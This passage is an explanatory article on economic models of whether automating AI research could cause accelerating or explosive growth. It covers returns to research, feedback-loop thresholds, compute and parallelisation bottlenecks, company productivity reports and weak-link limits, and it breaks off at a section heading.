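Here S is the machine's capability, in units that make any constant equal to 1, and its growth rate is S^(−β). If growth starts at 20% a year and β is 0.5, the rate falls to 10% by the time capability has quadrupled, and to 5% after it has quadrupled again. The yearly additions still get larger, from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8 times the original capability. If β is above 1, the additions shrink too. If β is zero, growth is exponential.

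Growth speeds up only if β is negative, in which case it is hyperbolic. Each machine can design a better one in all of these cases, as Good assumed, but his conclusion holds only when β is negative.

This β is a net figure. Improvements get harder to find as machines get better, which raises it, but better machines also do more research, which lowers it. The semi-endogenous research equation, dS/dt = δ·L^λ·S^(1−β), separates the two effects, because its β measures only how fast ideas get harder to find. If machines do all the research, then L, the amount of research labour, equals the amount of computing, C, multiplied by S, the work that each unit of computing can do. Substituting this gives

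dS/dt = δ · C^λ · S^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed amount of computing, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, the returns to research, is above 1. If r is 0.8, software that is 1% more efficient does 1% more research, which eventually leads to a further improvement of 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on. These gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 5%. If r is 1.3, each gain is larger than the one before.

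In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that S now measures how efficiently AI works rather than how intelligent it is. The equation therefore describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, whereas Good had in mind machines that think better. Ord regards the equation as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent.

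### Two feedback loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, adds machine researchers to a model of the whole economy. It builds on earlier work by Davidson and Korinek, two of its four authors, so it is not an independent check on that work.

In the model, the amount of AI labour is

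software quality × hardware quality × number of chips

Software quality is how much work AI does with a given number of calculations, and hardware quality is how many calculations a chip can perform. Doubling either of these, or the number of chips, doubles the amount of AI labour.

The technological loop works through research. Better software lets the same chips do more work, including designing better chips. Those chips run more AI, which can then improve the software further. Progress in software and chips together might sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

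In the economic loop, AI that helps to produce goods and services raises output, and a richer economy can buy more chips, which supply more AI labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the same thing happens within a single AI company. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing, even if the effect on the world economy is too small to notice. Using more computing for training also makes AI more capable, so this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without new ideas or better algorithms.

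Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loop to be slower than the research loop. A company can install better software on chips it already owns, but to get more chips it has to earn the money and wait for somebody to build them. The two loops also require AI to be good at different things. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, but remain much less useful for work whose quality is hard to measure. In that case, AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

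### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues reduce the model to one condition. They use "explosive" to mean faster than exponential, not growth of at least 30% a year. In this sense, growth is explosive if

f_Y + r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H + r_A·f_A/(1−α) > 1

Each f is an automation share, the fraction of workers' tasks in a sector that AI performs. The subscript Y stands for the production of final goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research, and A for general research, which raises the economy's total factor productivity. Each r is the returns to research in one of these research fields, and 1−α is labour's share of income.

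The condition comes from following a 1% increase in AI labour around both loops:

- AI does a fraction f_S of the work in software research, so that research expands by f_S per cent and software eventually improves by r_S·f_S per cent.
- Chips improve by r_H·f_H per cent in the same way.
- In production, effective labour rises by f_Y per cent. Once investment has enlarged the capital stock to match, output is f_Y per cent higher too.
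- General research raises productivity by r_A·f_A per cent. Output rises by more than that, r_A·f_A/(1−α) per cent, because a more productive economy also builds more machines.

The number of chips bought rises in proportion to output. AI labour is software quality times hardware quality times the number of chips, so it increases by the sum of all four percentages. If that sum is more than 1%, the original 1% increase has led to a larger one, and each round is larger than the last.

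Davidson and colleagues take r_S to be about 1. They set r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32, from the estimates by Bloom and colleagues for computer chips and the American economy, and they put labour's share at 0.6. The condition then becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A > 1

If AI performs 10% of tasks in every sector, the sum on the left-hand side is 0.75, so an extra 1% of AI labour leads to another 0.75%, then 0.57%, and the effect eventually fades. At 15%, the sum is 1.13 and growth accelerates. The table gives the threshold for different kinds of automation, assuming that AI performs no tasks in the other sectors.

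| Where AI does the work | Sum if fully automated | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | about 1 | about 100% |
| Final production only | 1 | 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | impossible |

The row for final production matches the earlier case in which machines do all the work but no research. The sum is exactly 1, so growth settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating. The last row is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's view that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it on its own.

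Hardware research accounts for two thirds of the total in the first row. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final production. With the values above, the effect is five times as large.

Giving hardware this much weight assumes that returns to chip research will stay as high as they were under Moore's law. If r_H fell to 1, AI would have to perform 28% of tasks everywhere, instead of 13%, to pass the threshold. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, puts the chance that better chip technology alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 65%. If r_H were certain to stay at 5, full automation would exceed the threshold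 fivefold, so the 65% presumably allows for much lower returns in future. Forethought's estimates are about 50% for software alone and about 80% for producing more chips.

The result for software research is relevant to a widely discussed claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that automating AI research would be enough to start intense feedback loops, and that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on an earlier version of the model, begins with this passage.

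With r_S at 1, fully automated software research is exactly at the threshold, so a slightly higher or lower value would change the answer. A little automation elsewhere makes the outcome much less sensitive to r_S. If AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors, those sectors would add about 0.33 to the sum, and r_S would only have to be above 0.67. Even with r_S below that, a very large automated workforce could produce a burst of rapid progress, so Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year doesn't depend on passing the threshold. The burst would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

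### How soon could it happen?

Automation can raise growth considerably without reaching the threshold. If each extra 1% of AI labour leads to another 0.5%, all the rounds add up to 2%. If it leads to another 0.9%, they add up to 10%. The same amount of additional automation therefore has a much larger effect close to the threshold than far below it. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 8% of tasks everywhere doubles the economy's steady growth rate, and automating 13% makes growth accelerate without limit.

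An economy just past the threshold could still take many decades to reach the singularity. Davidson and colleagues simulated three cases further past the threshold. The sums in the table come from the condition above.

| Tasks that AI performs | Sum | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |

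(The main text of the May 2026 version swaps the last two dates, but a figure caption has them in this order, and more automation should bring the date closer.)

The first case reaches the singularity soonest, although its sum is lower than the second's, probably because software already improves very quickly. According to the column, the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Software efficiency has therefore roughly tripled each year, while the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year. The condition shows whether growth will eventually accelerate, but how soon it does so also depends on how fast each sector is growing at the start.

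Six years is also not the time until GWP grows by 30% a year. In that simulation, AI performs only 5% of the tasks in final production. A millionfold increase in AI labour would only double the effective labour there, because 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. Better technology and more machines would eventually bring the increase in output to about threefold. Mathematically, infinite AI labour means infinite output if AI does even a tiny share of production. But for much of the six years, AI would probably improve much faster than GWP grew.

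Delays between improvements can also prevent a singularity, as Roodman noted, and Ord works out exactly when they do. He uses "generation time" to mean the time for one pass through the feedback loop, for example from one chip design to the next. A singularity is possible only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it stops shrinking, there can be no singularity, however large the improvement in each generation.

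The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the process stops accelerating after 45 months. From then on, computer speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year, and never reaches infinity.

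According to Ord, feedback loops in AI development take from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the most advanced chipmaking method. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the process and would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, continue at a very high but constant rate once that time stopped falling, and then level off. Such limits would prevent a singularity but might still allow growth of 30% a year.

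Delays matter most for hardware, which has the largest weight in the condition. Automating 20% of hardware research is enough to pass the threshold even if new factories take years to build, because the condition depends on the size of the eventual improvements, not on how long they take. With long delays, growth might accelerate only slowly.

### Assumptions behind the result

The four economists describe their conclusion as "a statement about possibility" and acknowledge several simplifications. One is that the simulations use investment rates of 41% and 25% of output, which may be higher than people would choose. Lower investment would delay the singularity but wouldn't change the 13% threshold, because the savings rate doesn't appear in the condition.

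The model also keeps the share of resources in each kind of research fixed. Companies would more likely move people and computing towards whichever research had become most profitable, which could make growth accelerate sooner. They might also move them out of fields that became less profitable. The simulated dates would therefore probably change if the model let firms respond to events.

A more serious simplification is that no task can hold back the rest. The model combines the work of people and AI as

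effective labour = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

With f at 13%, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies effective labour by about 2.5, and a millionfold increase by 6. Effective labour can grow without limit, even though people still do 87% of the tasks. If tasks were harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on the same 13% of tasks would raise effective labour by at most 32%. The low threshold therefore depends heavily on how easily tasks can be substituted. The economists agree that such weak links are important, though the paper also finds that fast enough automation of further tasks could overcome them.

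The model also assumes that enough copies of a less capable AI can replace a more capable one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible for AI research because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

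In that model, a software-driven explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI gets better at the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that people still have to do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same amount of computing across all of them. Automating a large share of software research would therefore not be enough if each automated task used too much computing.

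The evidence for r_S is also thin. Davidson and colleagues' value of about 1 lies between two estimates by Ege Erdil and others. The 2025 slides give these as 0.825 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.3 for other software. If r_S is 0.825, even fully automating software research would not reach the threshold by itself, but if it is 1.3, automating 77% of the research would be enough. The strength of chess programs is easy to measure, but research on them may be a poor guide to AI research, which also needs a lot of computing for experiments. Tadepalli instead uses data on recent AI progress and estimates the returns to research on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

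## How strong is the feedback loop in AI research now?

AI already writes code and runs experiments at the companies that develop it. Whether this could sustain an acceleration depends largely on r, the returns to software research. Estimates of r fall on both sides of the critical value of 1.

### Estimating the returns to software research

In a steadily growing field, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. If software efficiency triples each year (about 1.6 doublings) while the number of researchers grows 2.3-fold (about 1.2 doublings), r is 1.6/1.2, or about 1.3.

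Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises techniques for estimating r that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho developed in 2024. Chess ratings show how much engines improved each year, but for most other software, researchers have only an average rate of improvement and have to assume the rate was constant.

Research input is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first counted the papers published in each field. That misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which owe a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending.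 By this measure, research input doubled about 1.7 times a year while efficiency doubled 1.6 times, which makes r about 0.96.

The table sets these results beside others that Tadepalli and Forethought collected.

| Software | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models (OpenAI's staff and computing) | 0.96 | not calculated |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
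| Computer vision (papers) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Image recognition (training efficiency) | 1.4 | not given |
| Language models (papers) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | not given |

The estimate of r for language models halves when research input is measured by OpenAI's own resources instead of by papers. But OpenAI also uses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. Counting it would lower the measured growth of research input and so raise the estimate of r, though nobody knows how much of it to count.

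Estimates of progress differ even more. Tadepalli uses four estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, these imply values of r from 0.1 to 1.4. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, a tenfold yearly gain, would imply an r of 2.7. Because the range is so wide, a central estimate close to 1 is weak evidence that the true value is close to 1.

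### Can more researchers replace computing power?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If AI took over the research, the number of researchers could grow enormously, but if the number of chips stayed fixed, they would all have to share the same computers.

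Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, doubling the researchers alone raises that effort by only 26%. This cuts the effective r to a third of its value. Even their estimate for language models falls below 1, from 1.89 to 0.63, as do all their others.

This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and computing. If the elasticity is lower, a fixed amount of computing limits how fast research can go. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which the elasticity is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI speeds up software progress about 30-fold. At that elasticity, if researchers and computing have equal weight, the ceiling is a 2^5-fold, or 32-fold, speed-up. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is only 2-fold. A ceiling can still allow a burst of very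 fast progress, since a 30-fold speed-up would fit a year's work into 12 days.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models and got opposite results. In the first, researchers can replace computing fairly easily. The second allows for the possibility that useful experiments must be about as large as the best current AI models. In that model, researchers and computing are very strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without more computing.

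More efficient software would help in either case, because a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips. But this may not be enough if experiments have to keep growing along with the best models. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing their progress. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small models also work in large ones, although few organisations could afford the largest tests.

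Some evidence suggests that past progress in algorithms also depended on larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose figures Tadepalli uses, retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale multiplied efficiency by about 2,700, and the remaining changes multiplied it by only 2.6.

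Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, while raising T to 100 raises capability to 10,000. If real algorithms behaved like this, an AI that only improved algorithms would soon stop increasing capability. However, companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were planning them. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

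### Can a million researchers work at once?

The usual research equation allows for some duplication of work but puts no limit on how fast research can go. With λ at 0.75, a million times as many researchers make progress about 32,000 times as fast, so a year's progress takes 17 minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

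Trammell therefore proposes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work. Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example of such technology. What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly the technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds.
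- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it rise forever.

AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and a new copy starts with everything the others know. But they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Extra workers also can't speed up some experiments, because the steps have to happen in order.

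Nobody has measured these limits. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, high historical values of r are not enough to show that progress would explode, because human research teams never grew quickly enough to test the limits.

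### What AI companies report

Several companies have published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic staff thought AI made them about four times as productive, based on a survey for the documentation of the model Claude Mythos Preview. A 2026 survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also reports that the code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

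OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1% or less at the start, so much of the increase may reflect a very low starting point. It can grow 100-fold again only if it is still 1% or less.

AI's research judgement has improved too, at least in Anthropic's own tests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Companies' documentation also shows that models beat people who spent 8 to 40 hours on the same optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

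Anthropic's most direct measure is an index of how much of its research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and hasn't published the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result. Even if "leads" meant that Claude worked without help, an automation share of 26% and returns of about 1 would contribute only 0.26 towards the total of 1 needed for explosive growth.

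### From company reports to the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues use some of these figures to estimate how strong the loop is. They ask whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if human labour and training compute stopped growing. In outline, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage rise in one quantity caused by a 1% rise in another. The strength of the loop is the product of three of these:

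strength = returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

If the feedback loop's strength is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. The economists set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

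Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one by METR found that it slowed experienced programmers down. If AI went from having no effect on productivity to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, so a 1% improvement eventually becomes about 2.3%. If the true gain was only twofold, the strength is about 0.28. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

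The economists describe the calculation as very rough. It compares one Claude model's score with a survey about another. The survey results are probably exaggerated, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need computing. Both suggest that the loop is weaker than 0.56. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent improvements have probably helped research more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

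That conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research inputs still triple, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the reported gain of 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have more than tripled as companies began running more AI agents, which would raise the threshold again.

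The effect of capability on research effort can also be estimated from spending. Under the economists' assumptions, it equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold of 0.15, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. The economists ask for this share, among other figures, but no company publishes it.

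### Bursts of progress and narrow gains

AI could also speed up only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training requires two processes and AI can improve only one. If each process uses half the computation, making one a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by just under half. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

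A strong feedback loop in AI research might not make AI much better at other work. If each 1% improvement in algorithms weakened their effect on AI's broader abilities by 0.3%, the feedback from better algorithms to further algorithmic progress would have to exceed 1.3 instead of 1 for progress in those abilities to accelerate. Discoveries made while optimising algorithms could still spread to other abilities, for example if AI found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

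Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI is becoming able to do more research tasks, rather than the same tasks with less computing. He starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the variation in the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to computing. The resulting estimate of returns for capability is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but the 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below it.

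The 60% figure seems high for real research. It would mean that after four doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent pace, people would have less than 3% of their original work left. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, which probably makes them easier to automate than a whole research project.

In Tadepalli's simulations, both efficiency and capability improve fast enough for a software-driven explosion in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Efficiency has lower returns than capability in 80% of cases, and knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

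### Would a self-sustaining loop be easy to recognise?

Fast progress doesn't show that the loop is strong. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares AI research to an epidemic, in which each case has to cause more than one new case for the outbreak to grow. His reproduction number is

R = (gain from better AI × share of the gain that reaches the next system) / rate at which progress gets harder

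Suppose a small advance could raise research productivity by 10%, but only half of that gain survives testing and reaches the next AI model. If the same advance makes further progress 8% harder, R is 5/8, or about 0.6, and the effect fades. Hiring more people or buying more chips would speed up progress without changing R in this simple calculation. A company could therefore improve its models very quickly even if the feedback loop is weak.

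When R has only just passed 1, the extra acceleration is slow and hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Its speed is also limited, because each gain depends on the next model being ready. If R is 1.2 and a new model takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much the company spends. R can also fall back below 1 as ideas get harder to find.

Studying one company at a time could also miss a strong feedback loop. If each advance at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further advances at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone. Together, however, they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 needed to sustain one. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about the whole industry from Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures.

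Even a loop above the threshold needn't lead to a singularity. Ord shows that if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability instead of a power of it, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity, which is the path Trammell and Korinek describe. If growth were 10% a year at 10 times the starting capability, it would be 20% at 100 times and 60% at a million times. The few years of data on AI-assisted research are not enough to choose between these equations.

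### If AI did all the research

Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at 50% from software alone, 65% from chip technology and 80% from chip production. It puts the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. These estimates are higher than today's figures would suggest because they describe a future in which AI has taken over the work of improving AI. They don't account for regulation or other human obstacles.

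Forethought puts the chance that at least one of the three loops is strong enough at 90%. The chance would be about 97% if the loops were independent, but they could all fail for the same reason, for instance if greater intelligence did little to help research. For software, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and considers 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for limited computing. For chip technology, it starts with an estimate of 5 and lowers it to about 4 after several adjustments, some of them little more than guesses. It is most confident about chip production, because doubling the number of robots would double how many more they could build, and any improvement in their design would add to that.

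Other forecasters were more cautious about the next few years. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. These forecasts are compatible with Forethought's view, since AI might not take over all of the research by 2029. Both groups made their forecasts before the rapid increases that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

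## Can tasks that still need people hold growth back?

AI could improve very quickly without speeding up the economy much if production still depends on work that only people can do. Suppose a journey takes one hour in the air and two hours of driving, queuing and walking. Even if the plane became infinitely fast, the journey would still take two hours, making it only 1.5 times as fast as before. Any further gain would have to come from reducing the time spent on the ground.

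Economists call tasks like the driving and queuing weak links, because they are essential, slow to improve and limit how much the total can improve. The idea comes partly from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones uses weak links to explain why people have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. For example, people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

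The strength of weak links depends on how easily people can replace one task with another. The traveller might hold a video call and skip the journey altogether. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people use more of one thing relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of one task halves compared with everything else:

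- If σ is 2, people use four times as much of it and spend twice as much on it.
- If σ is 1, they use twice as much and spend the same.
- If σ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much and spend about 30% less.

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, an unlimited amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. A journey with several parts is an example with σ at 0.5, because the times of the parts add up.

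### Baumol's cost disease

When σ is below 1, sectors that improve quickly take up a shrinking share of spending. The economist William Baumol described the consequences in the 1960s, using live music as an example. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become increasingly expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

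Growth also slows as spending shifts toward work whose productivity rises slowly. If people spend half their income on manufactures, where productivity rises by 5% a year, and half on services, where it never rises, the economy grows by 2.5% a year at first. Productivity in manufactures keeps rising at the same rate, but if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, their share of spending falls to 23% after 50 years and growth falls to 1.1%. After 100 years, their share is 8% and growth is 0.4%.

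Computers seem to fit this pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. The earlier rise shows that the share can also grow for a while, as it would if firms found new tasks for computers faster than their prices fell.

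If AI does three quarters of a worker's tasks, the remaining quarter can become more valuable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out in slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. A driver whose whole job disappears doesn't get this benefit.

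### What would unlimited AI add?

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If one group of tasks produces Y1 and the rest produce Y2, total output Y follows

Y^(−q) = a · Y1^(−q) + b · Y2^(−q), where q = (1−σ)/σ

The constants a and b reflect how important each group is. With σ at 0.5, q is 1, and the two terms add up like the times in the journey. If Y1 becomes infinite, its term disappears. That term's share of the total equals s, the share of spending that goes on those tasks, so the right-hand side falls to 1−s of its old value. Output is therefore multiplied by

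(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of spending that AI makes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. Output would then rise by 19% if σ is 0.3 (the paper prints 18%), 50% if σ is 0.5 and 238% if σ is 0.75.

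The choice of σ matters a great deal, and Jones and Tonetti have changed theirs. Their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), use 0.5, and their March paper uses 0.3. By July, the blog Bayesian Investor quoted 0.2 from the version it discussed. Conversable Economist reports from Jones's published essay that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which also fits a σ of 0.2. With σ at 0.5, the same automation would double GDP.

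Jones and Tonetti support their choice of 0.3 for σ by citing a survey of many studies, which found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and individual studies that estimated it at between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such estimates as upper limits on σ because firms can switch whole tasks from people to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. This is a good reason to choose a value below the estimates, but it doesn't show how far below.

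The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle, since it holds output in the other tasks fixed. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the number of people doing those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3 and no extra capital for those tasks, total output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the true figure for the first few years is probably closer to 19%.

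These gains are all level effects, meaning they raise growth only temporarily. A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. That would nearly double the growth of income per person in a frontier economy over that decade, but it would be far short of explosive growth.

### Automating some tasks or all of them

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a similar model, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, to ask what happens as machines take over more tasks. In its simplest form, a machine does a fraction f of the tasks and people share the rest. If machines are so plentiful that only human work limits output, then

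output per person = h · (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

where h is how productive people are at a task. The exponent is larger than in the software calculation because workers who leave automated tasks now help with the others.

If f stops rising before it reaches 1, output per person eventually stops rising too, unless people get better at their work. With half of all tasks automated and σ at 0.5, output per person can't exceed 4h, however much the machines improve. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady. When that fraction is 2%, growth is about 2.9% a year if σ is 0.3, or 4% if σ is 0.5. This is one possible explanation for how growth could stay steady through 150 years of automation.

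The limit disappears only if f reaches 1. Output then depends on machines alone, as in the Y = A·K economy described earlier. According to Jones and Tonetti, the 2019 chapter finds that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both ordinary production and the production of ideas. So 95% and 100% automation have very different long-run consequences, and we can't tell from the past which to expect.

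### How much of past growth came from automation?

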